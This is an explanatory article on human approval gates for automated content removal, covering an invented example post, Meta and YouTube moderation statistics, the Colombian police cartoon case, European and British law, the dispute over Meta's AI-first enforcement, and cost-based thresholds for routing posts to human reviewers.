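# Human approval gates for automated content removal

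## What an approval gate is and where it sits in a removal system

Large online platforms use software to find posts, images and videos that break their rules, and often to remove them. The software makes mistakes, some of which a person could easily spot. For example, it can flag a post that reports an insult as if the post were the insult itself. An approval gate is a step meant to catch such mistakes before they take effect. It holds a proposed automated removal until a person, called the reviewer, approves or rejects it, or until a set time runs out. Much of the public evidence on how these gates work comes from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Software agents that need a user's permission before deleting a file have the same structure.

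### One post, from detection to appeal

Suppose that a woman writes on a social network that a man on the morning bus called her brother a slur. She spells the word out and adds that somebody on the bus should have spoken up. The network forbids slurs as attacks but lets people quote them in order to condemn them, so her post breaks no rule. (The post, the network and the figures in this example are invented.)

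At 9:00 a classifier flags the post. A classifier is a program that has learned from earlier human decisions to estimate how likely a post is to break a rule. Platforms also use other detection methods. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) lists limits on how fast an account may act, and tools that compare new material with copies of content the company has already judged to break its rules.

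The classifier gives the bus post a score of 0.87. On this network, software immediately removes anything that scores above 0.98 and ignores anything below 0.80. Between those values, it can only propose removal, and the proposal waits for a reviewer. The bus post joins the queue for hate speech in English. These thresholds are a simple routing rule, which determines whether a case is removed at once, left alone or sent to a reviewer, and which reviewer gets it. Real platforms sort cases in a similar way. Meta's *How review teams work* (2024) explains that when the company's technology can't determine whether a post is bullying, it sends the post to reviewers with the right subject knowledge and language, who can pass it on to specialists.

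The network must also decide what happens to the post while it awaits review. It can leave the post up, hide it, put a warning in front of it or show it to fewer people. This choice is called the hold state. In this example, the post stays up, and an expiry rule makes the removal proposal lapse if no reviewer gets to it within 24 hours. Another network might let the removal go through on expiry, in which case a long enough queue would make removal automatic again.

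At 11:00 a reviewer opens the case. She sees the post, the rule and perhaps some help with interpreting the word. Meta gives some reviewers a tool that highlights slurs, and may also give them background on a word's use, because a slur that one person uses as hate speech can be self-empowering for another. At 11:02 the reviewer rejects the removal. The post stays up, and its author may never learn that removal was considered.

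If the reviewer approves the removal, the software carries it out, and the author receives a notice and can appeal. YouTube, for instance, emails the user an explanation of the decision and the policy or law behind it. The system should record the score, the rule, the reviewer, the times and the decision, whether or not the reviewer approves the removal.

### Review after removal, appeal and sampling

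"Human in the loop" is loosely defined, and companies can truthfully apply it to arrangements in which no person sees a post until after it is removed. The table shows what each arrangement would mean for the bus post.

| Arrangement | When a person looks | What it can do for the post |
|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | Before the removal | Keep it from coming down |
| Review after removal | After the removal, on the platform's own initiative | Bring it back |
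| Appeal | After the removal, once the author complains | Bring it back |
| Sampling for quality control | After the removal, if the post happens to fall in the sample | Add one error to an estimate |

Only the gate can prevent the removal, but how well it protects the author depends on the hold state, meaning whether the post stays visible while it waits for review. If the network hides the post for the two hours it waits, the author loses her readers for that time, whatever the reviewer decides.

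Appeals and post-removal review both correct many mistakes. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, in its pages on hateful conduct, attributes restored posts both to appeals and to problems the company finds itself. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years under the Digital Services Act, the European Union law that gives users a right to challenge moderation decisions. Each reversal came after the decision had already affected someone's content or account.

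For the first half of 2025, Meta reports a median of 0.9 hours to decide complaints from people whose content or accounts it had acted against on Facebook and Instagram. A removed post is down for longer than that, because its author must first notice the removal and complain. Many authors never complain. In the European Union over those six months, Facebook removed 23.8 million posts and other items of ordinary user content and received 2.25 million complaints about such removals, or roughly one for every ten or eleven items removed.

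Unlike an approval gate, sampling measures how often the company is wrong. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how staff sample content that the company has already acted on and label each item as violating or not. Two people may label the same item, with a third to break a tie, so this check can be more careful than an ordinary review. But because it happens after the company has acted, it would not have prevented the removal of the bus post, even if every reviewer agreed that the post broke no rule.

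Another check happens before a new tool goes live. Meta first has the tool only log what it would have done, and reviewers judge the results. This check can keep a bad classifier out of service, but it does not help the person who wrote a particular post once the classifier is running.

### Measuring errors and time

A wrongful removal, which engineers call a false positive, is the removal of content that breaks no rule. Precision is the share of proposed removals that are correct. If the network's classifier proposes removing 100 posts for slurs, and 90 are attacks while ten only quote the word, as the bus post does, its precision is 90%. Without a gate, the network wrongly removes those ten posts.

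If a reviewer checks those 100 proposals, rejects six of the ten mistaken ones and approves everything else, the network carries out 94 removals, of which four are wrongful. About 96% of its completed removals are then correct, even though the classifier is no better than before. The published figures also measure precision after review. Meta estimates precision from content it has already acted on, so the estimate covers the combined work of its software and reviewers and does not directly measure how accurate the proposals were when they reached a reviewer.

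The overturn rate is the share of reviewed cases in which the reviewer reverses the first decision, and in this example it is 6%. It counts all reversals, including any that are mistaken. A careless reviewer who rejected six of the 90 correct proposals and approved all ten wrong ones would also have a rate of 6%.

Meta's "automation overturn rate" differs from the overturn rate among reviewed cases because it is the percentage of all content removed by automated means that the company later restored. Meta reported a rate of 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined in the first half of 2025. Most of those removals may never have had a second look. If people reviewed 100 of 1,000 automated removals on appeal and restored 41 posts, Meta's measure would be 4.1%, while the overturn rate among reviewed cases would be 41%.

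The real appeal figures show a similar gap. Facebook restored 786,034 items in the European Union after complaints about removals. That is about 35% of the number of complaints, though some of the restored items belonged to complaints from an earlier period. People who think they have been wronged are more likely to appeal, so this does not mean that a third of all removals were wrong. Meta cautions that some restored content was not an error and that some errors are never restored, and it calls the measure only "directionally" accurate, so 4.1% does not mean that automation is right 96% of the time. The rate also varies by language. For ordinary Facebook content it was 10.7% in English, 18.5% in German and 23.1% in Italian. None of the 24 languages in Meta's list had a rate as low as 4.1%, probably because the combined figure also includes accounts and other material.

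Time to decision runs from the proposal to the final human decision. For the bus post it was 122 minutes, with 120 spent waiting and two spent reading. Reporting the two parts separately is useful because the total can hide a rushed review. It would have barely changed if the reviewer had spent only ten seconds on the post. Hiring more reviewers shortens the wait but does not fix rushed reading.

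### Why most removals cannot wait

Meta told the Oversight Board, a body it set up to review its moderation decisions, that it was making about 100 million enforcement attempts on content every day. In its *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*, the Board pointed out that at that volume, a company that was right 99% of the time would still make a million mistakes a day. The cross-check programme delays enforcement on selected posts so that people can review them further.

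The figure dates from around 2021, and the 99% was illustrative rather than measured. Newer data measure accuracy among completed removals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) states that people produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram that quarter, and that Meta removed less than 1% of them, including less than 0.1% removed by mistake. It reports precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, which means about one removal in ten was an error. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) states that by the end of the first half of 2026, precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram.

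Meta counted more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and more than 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, according to Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, an article for the conservative news site The Post Millennial. Together, that is about 570,000 a day. Since Meta's precision figures imply that about a tenth of removals are wrongful, the total would be somewhat more than five million removals a day. This doesn't show a fall from 100 million, because that figure counts enforcement attempts, not completed removals.

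If a person had to review every case, at roughly one minute each, 100 million cases a day would fill about 208,000 eight-hour shifts. Meta's whole safety and security team numbers around 40,000, and many of them are not reviewers. Five million cases a day would fill about 10,400 shifts. A company of Meta's size could perhaps staff those, but its reviewers would spend much of their time reading spam, and the spam would stay up (or innocent posts would stay hidden) until they had reviewed it.

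Limiting the gate to certain kinds of removal can reduce reviewers' workload. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) reports that the company acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam on Facebook each quarter, but on fewer than ten million pieces of content for violence and incitement. Reviewing ten million cases a quarter at a minute each would take about 230 eight-hour shifts a day. Reviewers would need more time than that because they would also have to read the proposals they reject, but the order of magnitude is manageable.

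Without an approval gate, a faulty classifier can wrongly remove posts as fast as it scores them. Meta acknowledges in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that a bug more than doubled its false positives for a very brief period in late 2025. Meta does not say where the fault lay, so it is hard to know whether a gate would have caught it.

### How platforms say they divide the work

YouTube and Meta both say they divide decisions between automated systems and human reviewers according to the systems' confidence. YouTube says its systems may decide alone when they have high confidence that content breaks a rule, but that "in the majority of cases" they flag it to a trained reviewer. As described, this step is an approval gate, because the reviewer evaluates the content before the company takes any action.

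YouTube gives no numbers with the claim, which is about flagged videos. The claim could be true even if software made most of the removals. Suppose 1,000 videos are flagged, software removes 400 outright, and reviewers approve the removal of 200 of the other 600. A person saw most of the flagged videos first, but two thirds of the removals were still automatic.

Meta puts more weight on automation. Singh's *How Meta decides when AI can remove posts* (August 2026) quotes a 2020 explanation in which the company said that its systems may remove content when they are "near-certain" that it breaks the rules, and that less certain cases go to review teams in order of priority. Priority depends on how severe the harm could be, how fast the content is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) announces a phased move to "AI-first enforcement"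 that reserves the most complex and high-impact decisions for people.

Near-certainty is the software's own estimate, and it can be wrong about posts like the one the woman on the bus wrote. Singh reports a complaint that Indian officials made to Meta in August 2026. Meta's system had taken down a government department's post about the extradition of "pro-Khalistan" fugitives, meaning supporters of a separate Sikh state. An official who attended the meetings blamed the term and said that a human reviewer could have prevented the error. This is one side's account, from an unnamed source, and Meta says that it trains its systems to weigh context and does not rely on fixed lists of keywords. The government asked the company not to let AI decisions alone take content down.

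How far Meta relies on automation varies widely from one rule to another. Meta gives these figures for ordinary user content on Facebook in the European Union from January to June 2025 (the percentages are calculated from its counts):

| Rule | Removals | Removals by automation | Automated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 10,881,509 | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 2,699,160 | 94% |
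| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 453,083 | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 199,250 | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 682,851 | 75,997 | 11% |
| All rules, including others | 23,800,120 | 19,339,681 | 81% |

The remainder is not a count of removals that passed through a gate, because Meta's reviewers work on material that users have reported as well as material that its technology has selected. A removal that starts with a user's report was never an automated proposal. So at most about half of the hateful conduct removals went through anything like an approval gate, and the true share could be much lower. The table also leaves out proposals that reviewers rejected. If a reviewer at Meta had kept the bus post up, it would not appear in these figures, because nothing was removed.

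## Deciding which removals must wait for a person

When a platform cannot hold every removal for human review, five factors help it choose which ones to hold: how much harm the content does if it stays up, how much harm a wrongful removal does, whether the platform can undo the removal, how much the decision depends on context, and how many further actions the removal triggers.

### The five tests

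A gate keeps harmful content up longer if the platform leaves posts visible while they wait for review. Suppose, as before, that a classifier proposes 100 removals for slurs, ten of them mistaken, and that a reviewer catches six of the ten. If every post stays up for two hours while it waits, the gate saves six innocent posts but leaves 90 attacks up two hours longer than automatic removal would. A designer might accept that trade-off for insults but not for threats that give a person's home address, even if the classifier and the reviewer were equally accurate on both.

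The harm of a wrongful removal varies just as widely, but a platform can easily leave it out of the calculation. Meta's ranking of cases by severity, spread and likelihood of a violation, which Singh describes, does not include it. If a classifier flagged a report of police violence and a holiday snapshot under the same rule with the same score, and both were spreading equally fast, they would rank equally, although the public would lose far more if the report were removed.

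Whether a platform can undo a removal depends partly on what it keeps. The European Union's 2021 regulation on terrorist content online requires companies to keep removed terrorist content for six months, partly so that they can restore it if a complaint or court challenge succeeds. But a restored post does not regain the readers it lost while it was down, and a post about today's demonstration will matter little next month. Restoring content also does not reverse consequences outside the platform, such as a report the company has made to the police about a user over an image.

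Context matters most when the same words or picture can break a rule in one post but not in another. Meta gives the example of bullying, where a reviewer may need to work out who the target is and whether the author meant harm. A human reviewer has an advantage over software here only if she can see the surrounding material, such as the caption and the rest of the conversation.

The number of removals that follow from an approval depends on what the reviewer approves. Approving the removal of one comment affects only that comment, but adding a picture to a list that software checks every upload against may remove thousands of posts that the reviewer will never see.

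### Spam, abuse images, war photographs and account closures

The table applies the tests to four common cases. The entries are judgements, not measurements.

| Test | Spam | Known abuse image | News photograph from a war | Account closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm if it stays up | Small per post, large in bulk | Severe each time someone sees it | Usually small | Varies, large for a scammer |
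| Harm if the removal is wrong | Usually small | Small for the post, severe if it leads to a false accusation | Large, since readers lose news and perhaps evidence | Large |
| Can the platform undo it? | Mostly | The removal yes, a police report no | The removal yes, the lost audience no | Partly |
| Dependence on context | Little | Almost none for a true copy | Heavy | Often heavy |
| Further actions | Many, if a new rule is faulty | Every copy comes down | None, unless someone adds it to a matching list | All the account's posts disappear |
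| Should it wait? | No, but check new rules first | No, but check the list entry first | Yes | Yes, for established accounts |

Spam is the clearest case for letting software remove posts without human approval, as Facebook nearly always does. The risk comes more from the rule than from any single post. For example, a rule against posting the same link in many groups could remove posts from every charity sharing the address of a flood shelter. Reviewers can find such problems in a trial run before the rule goes live, without delaying any individual removal.

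Software detects known images of child sexual abuse by comparing a digital fingerprint of each upload with the fingerprints of images that people have already identified. An approval gate would make another person look at the same picture every time it was uploaded, without learning anything new. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, counts sparing moderators from horrific material as the main benefit of automation. A person should therefore check an image when it is added to the list of known images. Images that a classifier merely suspects are different, because nobody has looked at them yet.

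A picture of a dead soldier may be reporting, mourning or boasting, depending on who posts it and what they write beside it. The preamble to the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) states that an eyewitness video of a possible crime is not illegal content merely because it shows an illegal act. Removing such material can also hide evidence. EFF quotes a 2020 warning from Human Rights Watch that there is no way to know how much potential evidence of serious crimes is disappearing.

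The risk is greater in some languages. According to leaked documents cited by EFF, Meta's systems for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content "77 percent of the time". That figure is several years old, and it presumably means that 77% of the deletions were wrong, not that the systems deleted 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts.

Closing an account takes down everything its owner has posted, including posts that broke no rule, and may cut the owner off from customers and friends. The evidence against an account is often a pattern of behaviour over months, which takes time to review. If an account seems to be used for a scam, the platform can block it from posting or sending messages while a person reviews it. A batch of accounts that a program created ten minutes ago is closer to spam and need not wait. Meta involves a person later in the process, when its staff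 make the final decision on an appeal against the disabling of an account.

### The Colombian police cartoon

In September 2020, during widespread protests in Colombia after a police killing, a Facebook user there posted a cartoon as a comment on someone else's post. The cartoon imitated the crest of the National Police. Three figures in uniform, with batons raised, appeared to be kicking and beating a person lying on the ground with blood under their head. Its text included "Bolillo y Pata", which Meta translated as "Baton and Kick". The cartoon broke none of Facebook's rules and stayed up for 16 months.

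In January 2022, Meta's software removed a comment containing a cartoon. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) traces the removal to a reviewer who had mistakenly added the same image to a Media Matching Service bank, which is Meta's name for a list of images that its software should recognise. Meta turns each banked image into a string of data, called a hash, and sets the bank to delete matching images, put a warning over them or ignore them. This bank was for criminal organisations, and its matches were removed automatically. Meta can also set a bank to search existing posts, which is presumably how the software found a 2020 comment that had only three views.

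When the user appealed, Meta upheld the removal but changed the reason from its policy on dangerous organisations to its policy on violence and incitement. It later accepted that both decisions were wrong and restored the comment about a month after removing it, once the Board had selected the case.

Other users had also lost copies of the picture. They appealed against 215 of these removals and won 210 of the appeals (98%). This suggests the cartoon was not a hard case, since reviewers who looked at it on appeal nearly always found that it broke no rule. Even so, Meta left the image in the bank, so its software could keep removing other copies. After the Board took the case, Meta reversed all the remaining removals and their penalties. Meta barred the Board from disclosing the total number of removals, saying that the figure did not accurately reflect the quality of its matching systems.

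Meta told the Board that two reviewers must agree before an image is added to a bank under this policy, but also that "a human reviewer" had added the cartoon by mistake. The decision does not reconcile the two statements. Either two people made the same mistake or the check did not work as Meta described.

The removals and successful appeals also triggered an alert to Meta's engineers around the time the comment was removed. When the Board raised the case a month later, Meta had still not reviewed the image or taken it out of the bank. The Board couldn't establish whether the engineers had passed the alert to the people who could re-examine the cartoon.

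The Board recommended that a high rate of successful appeals trigger a new review of the banked image, with a time limit on that review. Meta's reply, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, describes an "appeals circuit breaker" that the company expected more of its teams to adopt. The breaker pauses action on a cluster of matching content after a small number of successful appeals, if enough of the appeals succeed, so that people can review the content again.

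Meta declined to publish error rates for its banks under each policy. It argued that figures for one component would give an incomplete picture, because a later step may correct an earlier error. In the cartoon case, the later step corrected 210 errors one at a time without fixing what caused them.

An extra check before an image is added to a bank can take far less time than reviewing every post it matches. For an image that matches 10,000 posts, a third reviewer might spend five minutes on the check, while a one-minute review of every match would take about 167 hours. The software could also show that reviewer how many existing posts the entry would remove. A count in the thousands for an image that hardly anyone had reported would be a good reason to look again.

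### What the law requires

None of the main European and British rules requires a person to approve every removal in advance. The EU regulation on terrorist content comes closest. Article 5 applies once a national authority has found that a company is exposed to such content, for example because the company has received at least two final removal orders in the previous 12 months. The company must then take measures against terrorist content, but it may choose which. If it chooses technical measures, it must have safeguards, "in particular through human oversight and verification", to avoid removing other material. FRA, the EU's agency for fundamental rights, also reads the article as allowing automated tools subject to human oversight.

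The regulation does not specify when the verification must happen. Since the verification is meant to avoid wrongful removals, the rule is most naturally read as requiring a check beforehand, at least in doubtful cases. A company could still argue that checking samples and correcting the software is enough. Where an authority orders the removal of a particular item, the company has one hour to comply, which leaves little time for human approval.

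The Digital Services Act requires human involvement later, when someone complains about a removal. Under Article 20(6), which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, platforms must decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not by automated means alone. That provision on its own would let a platform remove a post without human involvement and bring in staff only if the author complains. Since few authors complain, the duty doesn't help most people whose posts are removed. It's also weaker than a rule that a person must decide each complaint, because staff can supervise a process without reading every case.

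In the United Kingdom, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Special rules apply if the decision also has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person whose data it uses. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change that took effect on 5 February 2026 as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by London's public-sector innovation office with the law firm Shoosmiths, lists rights to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision, all of which people can use only after the decision is made.

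It is uncertain how far the British rules apply to content removal. Deleting one spam comment is unlikely to count as a significant decision, but closing an account through which someone earns a living is much more likely to. With a working approval gate, such a closure would no longer be solely automated. That gives platforms a reason to build gates, but also to describe a hurried click as meaningful involvement. LOTI's report warns that the review must be more than a token gesture.

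Ofcom, the British communications regulator, issues codes of practice under the Online Safety Act 2023. A platform that follows the codes counts as meeting the duties they cover, but it may meet those duties in other ways. For software that matches uploads against known child abuse images, the code on illegal content recommends that people review an appropriate proportion of the matches, so not every removal has to wait for a person.

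Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems, though it is sometimes cited as a general right to such oversight. A system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products or has a use listed in the Act, such as hiring, education, credit scoring, policing or border control. Removing posts under a platform's rules is not on the list, so Article 14 generally does not cover content moderation. A moderation tool that read emotions from the faces in a video could be covered because of that function. Software that rates the reviewers' performance is more likely to be covered than the software whose proposals they check, because monitoring workers is on the list.

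### The dispute over Meta's AI-first enforcement

Little law covers review before removal, so the choice is mostly left to companies. Meta moved further towards automation in March 2026, when it announced AI-first enforcement. It said it would make the change only when the technology had consistently outperformed its existing systems in all its tests. Meta compares the software's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. It reported that in early tests on adult sexual solicitation, the new systems found more than twice as much violating content as people did and cut the rate of mistakes by over 60%.

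heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* relays a June Financial Times report that large language models had already replaced half of all requests for human review at Meta. According to the same report, Meta planned to have AI handle nine in ten moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, another account of the report, dates the replacement of that first half to 2025. If that is right, much of the change came before Meta publicly set out its condition.

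Some of those requests may have been proposed removals that would otherwise have waited for a person. If so, the approval gate has become a second automated check. That isn't necessarily worse for users. Meta says that in its tests, the language models made 13% fewer errors than people on average and caught 10% more real violations. It denies that it is doing this to save money, although the Financial Times's sources expected savings of billions of dollars a year.

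Meta employees dispute the claim of steady improvement. One told the Financial Times that the models still remove or hide harmless posts and that there is too little oversight for such a fast rollout. Others spoke anonymously to The Guardian in November. According to their account, summarised in Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026), Meta had cut some moderation teams to a half or a third of their former size, and the software often misread context, especially outside English. They said each fault reaches more users because software works faster than people. Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Rối loạn bên trong bộ phận kiểm duyệt nội dung của Meta* adds that one employee tried several times to find particular moderation teams, only to learn that they no longer existed.

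These accounts come from a few insiders, some of whom may fear for their own jobs. They can show that teams shrank and that mistakes happen, but not whether the models make more mistakes than the people they replaced.

Outside counts don't show how often automated removals are wrong. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 657 incidents in the first half of 2026, including 514 on Meta's platforms, Infobae reports. It had counted 210 on Meta's platforms in all of 2025. Báo Hà Tĩnh compares the 210 with all 657, which exaggerates the rise. The group can record only the cases it learns about, and a listed case doesn't prove that the decision was wrong or that AI made it. Its figures on appeals may be more useful. Of 296 cases where users said they appealed, only 98 have a documented response, and nobody knows how many of those responses came from a person. In June,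 the Oversight Board advised Meta to improve its explanations and appeals for disabled accounts, with human review in difficult cases.

The broadest demand came from the Indian government, which asked that content not be taken down on the decision of AI alone. Officials raised the issue with Meta executives between 5 and 10 August, after a Facebook and Instagram post by Prime Minister Narendra Modi temporarily disappeared during student protests in Delhi. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, apologised to the information technology minister. It is unclear from Singh's article whether software or a person took down the post.

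Taken literally, the request covers spam as well as politics, so people would have to review millions of removals a day. It might also fail to prevent another case like the Colombian cartoon, where a person made the original decision and software repeated it. The request also comes from a government whose own posts had been removed. Unlike a prime minister, who can get an apology from a senior executive, most people whose posts are removed have only the appeal form.

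In July, EFF set out a more limited position than India's. EFF accepts that automated moderation is permanent and asks under what conditions companies should use it. In its view, software should help human moderators by flagging and prioritising content, and people should interpret context, handle sensitive cases and promptly decide appeals. It also says companies should regularly audit their systems for bias, particularly in languages with little training data.

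EFF does not ask for human review before every removal. It relies on the Santa Clara Principles, content moderation standards that allow automated removal when there is "sufficiently high confidence" in the quality and accuracy of the process. It also wants lawmakers to avoid rules that would in effect force companies to automate. A very short legal deadline can do this because a platform may be unable to find enough reviewers to meet it.

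### What Meta has not published

Meta's 13% figure comes from internal tests. Infobae notes that accounts of the tests do not explain how Meta ran them, what it counted as an error or which languages it included, and that nobody has checked the result independently. Without the underlying error rates, it is hard to know what the figure means for users. If people are wrong in 10 of every 100 cases, a system with 13% fewer errors is wrong in 8.7. If people are wrong in 30, the system is wrong in about 26, which is too many for it to remove war photographs on its own.

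An average can also hide large differences between rules. If Meta measured mistakes on sexual solicitation the same way as mistakes overall, a cut of more than 60% there means that the other areas together improved by less than 13%, and some may have become worse. Differences between languages could be just as large. Meta says that the new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, but that figure doesn't measure how accurate they are in each language. EFF cites a 2025 report in which the Center for Democracy and Technology found inconsistent and inaccurate labels in data for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili, partly because companies had hired few annotators who speak them.

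It is also unclear which model produced the figure, and a result for one model would not necessarily hold for another. The Financial Times reported that Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and had recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark.

To test the claim, outsiders would need error counts for people and for each model on the same posts, broken down by rule and language, with wrongful removals and missed violations counted separately. They would also need to know who decided the right answers and how long the human reviewers had for each case, since a model may make fewer errors than a contractor who has a few seconds per post but more than a specialist who has ten minutes.

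For an approval gate, the most useful missing number is how many mistakes people and the model have in common. Suppose that, in 1,000 cases, people get 100 wrong and a model gets 87 wrong, which is 13% fewer. If the model mostly fails on posts that people read correctly, a reviewer who checks its proposed removals could catch many of its errors, and the two together would do better than either alone. If both fail on the same posts, the reviewer mostly adds delay. Meta trained its models partly on past decisions by human reviewers, so they may have learned some of the reviewers' mistakes.

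## Setting the rules that route a case to review

After a platform decides which kinds of removal may need human review, it still has to sort individual posts. Platforms commonly set two thresholds on the classifier's score, like the 0.98 and 0.80 in the bus example, and send only the posts that score between them to a reviewer. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar division between clear and ambiguous cases at Meta and TikTok. Two of its four authors work at Meta.

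### Calibration

Thresholds only make sense if the score works as a probability. When a classifier is calibrated, about 80% of the posts it scores at 0.8 break the rule. A classifier can rank posts well without being calibrated. If an engineer halved every score, the posts would stay in the same order, but none would reach an upper threshold of 0.82.

Scores that only rank cases are enough for some purposes. In simulations by Gocmen and colleagues, a method for ordering the review queue kept its advantage even when the violation probabilities were uncalibrated. A threshold depends more on calibration, because it compares the score with a fixed number.

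Calibration is harder with large language models because a model's statement that it is 90% sure is not based on measured accuracy. One alternative is to ask the model the same question several times and count how many answers agree. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) warn in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* that strong agreement does not guarantee a correct answer, so the system still has to learn from human reviews how accurate the model is at each level of agreement.

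To check calibration, a platform can group posts by score, draw a random sample from each group and have people label the samples without seeing the scores. If 65 of 100 sampled posts with scores around 0.8 violate the policy, the routing rule should treat a score of 0.8 as a 65% chance of a violation. The samples must include posts that the software removed or left up without human review, since ordinary review covers only posts with scores in the middle range.

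Measuring the share of posts at a given score that break a rule takes about 400 labelled posts, if the share is near 80% and the estimate must be within four percentage points with 95% confidence. For ten score groups in each of 24 languages, that comes to nearly 100,000 labels per rule. Pooling the languages reduces the number of labels needed, but it can hide serious errors. Suppose that 1,000 posts score 0.85 and 850 of them break the rule, so the score looks accurate. If 900 of the posts are in English and 100 are in Arabic, the violations might include 801 of the English posts (89%) but only 49 of the Arabic ones. An upper threshold of 0.82 would then remove all 100 Arabic posts, about half of them wrongly.

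Meta faces the same shortage of samples when it measures precision, and if a category has too few, it uses the precision of the next broader grouping. A platform that calibrated this way would judge posts in small languages by an average drawn mostly from large ones.

Calibration can also fail when the news changes what people post. Suppose that of every 100 posts scoring 0.8 for a slur, 80 are attacks and 20 quote the word to condemn it. Then a politician uses the slur on television, and three times as many people quote it while the number of attacks stays the same. The classifier still gives these posts 0.8, but only 80 of every 140 are attacks, or 57%. A calibration check from last month would miss this change. The platform needs fresh samples during such events, or a temporary rule that sends more posts about the topic to reviewers.

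### Deriving the thresholds from costs

With a calibrated score, a platform can calculate where to set the thresholds. Let p be the probability that a post breaks the rule. Suppose the platform assigns a loss of 10 to a wrongful removal, 10 to a violation left up, and 1 to a review. The post stays up while it waits for review, which adds another loss of 1 if it is a violation. Only the ratios between these losses affect the thresholds.

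| Choice | Expected cost | p = 0.05 | p = 0.50 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the post up | 10p | 0.50 | 5.00 | 9.50 |
| Remove it at once | 10(1 − p) | 9.50 | 5.00 | 0.50 |
| Review by a perfect reviewer | 1 + p | 1.05 | 1.50 | 1.95 |
| Review with 10% errors either way | 2 + p | 2.05 | 2.50 | 2.95 |
| Reviewer who approves everything | 11 − 9p | 10.55 | 6.50 | 2.45 |

If reviewers make no errors, the platform should send a post to review when p, the probability that it breaks the rules, is between about 0.11 and 0.82. In that range, review has a lower expected loss (1 + p) than either leaving the post up (10p) or removing it immediately (10(1 − p)). Review is better than leaving the post up when p is above 1/9, and better than immediate removal when p is below 9/11.

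A reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time, whether or not the post is a violation, adds an expected cost of 1 to every case, which narrows the band to between 2/9 and 8/11, or about 0.22 to 0.73. At an error rate of 35% the band disappears, and the platform would do better to act on the score alone.

If a reviewer approves every removal, the gate is worse than no gate. Every wrongful removal still happens, the platform pays for the review, and violations stay up until it is done. The total loss is then 1 + p higher than with immediate removal, at every value of p.

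The review band moves when the costs change. If wrongly removing a war photograph costs 30, the upper threshold rises to about 0.94. For threats that include a home address, missing a violation might cost 50 and leaving it up while it waits for review might cost 5. If the reviewer makes no mistakes, the band then runs from about 0.02 to 0.60, so the software removes many more posts at once and ignores almost none.

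The calculation also works backwards, to find the costs that existing thresholds imply. With a perfect reviewer and the same costs for review and waiting, the invented network's upper threshold of 0.98 implies that a wrongful removal is as bad as 99 reviews. Its lower threshold of 0.80 implies that a violation left up is as bad as only 2.25 reviews. The network probably set the lower threshold there because it has too few reviewers to look at anything below 0.80, though it may really care that much more about wrongful removals.

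These costs are judgements, and a gate can easily cost more than it saves. In the earlier example of 100 proposals, where the reviewer caught six of the ten mistakes, immediate removal costs 100 units, at 10 per wrongful removal. The gate costs 230: 100 for the reviews, 90 for violations that stay up during the wait and 40 for the four remaining mistakes. The gate is worthwhile only if a wrongful removal costs more than about 32 times as much as a review, or if the score can identify the doubtful proposals so that the others can be removed immediately.

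### Why the thresholds should move with the queue

The calculation so far treats each post separately, but every case sent to review also delays the cases behind it. If that delay adds 2 units of harm per review, the band for a perfect reviewer narrows from 0.11–0.82 to 0.33–0.64. If it adds 3.5 units, the band disappears. A post that scores 0.25 may be worth reviewing on a quiet morning, but during a riot, reviewing it could keep a reviewer from something much worse.

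Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, modeled this problem mathematically. In their model, software classifies each new post as one to keep or remove, decides whether to admit it to the review queue, and chooses which waiting post a reviewer sees next. The software has access only to a post's type, meaning features such as its format or the presence of a sensitive word, while a reviewer can see how harmful the particular post is.

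Fixed thresholds on the average harm of a type of post have two faults. First, the average hides how much posts of the same type differ. If every post of a type is very slightly harmful, review achieves little, even though the type is borderline. Review achieves a lot if half the posts are dangerous and half are valuable. Second, fixed thresholds don't account for changes in the number of posts or reviewers.

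Their algorithm, BACID, compares what a review could save with the length of the queue. For each type, it takes the average loss per time step from leaving all such posts up and the average loss from removing them all. The smaller of the two, r, is the unavoidable loss without review. The algorithm multiplies r by the post's lifetime ℓ, the number of time steps in which people will still view it. It admits the post if

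β × r × ℓ ≥ Q,

where Q is the number of posts of that type already waiting. The weight β is 1/√(Kℓ_max), where K is the number of types and ℓ_max is the longest lifetime. When a reviewer becomes free, the algorithm picks the type with the largest product of queue length and review speed, and takes its oldest post.

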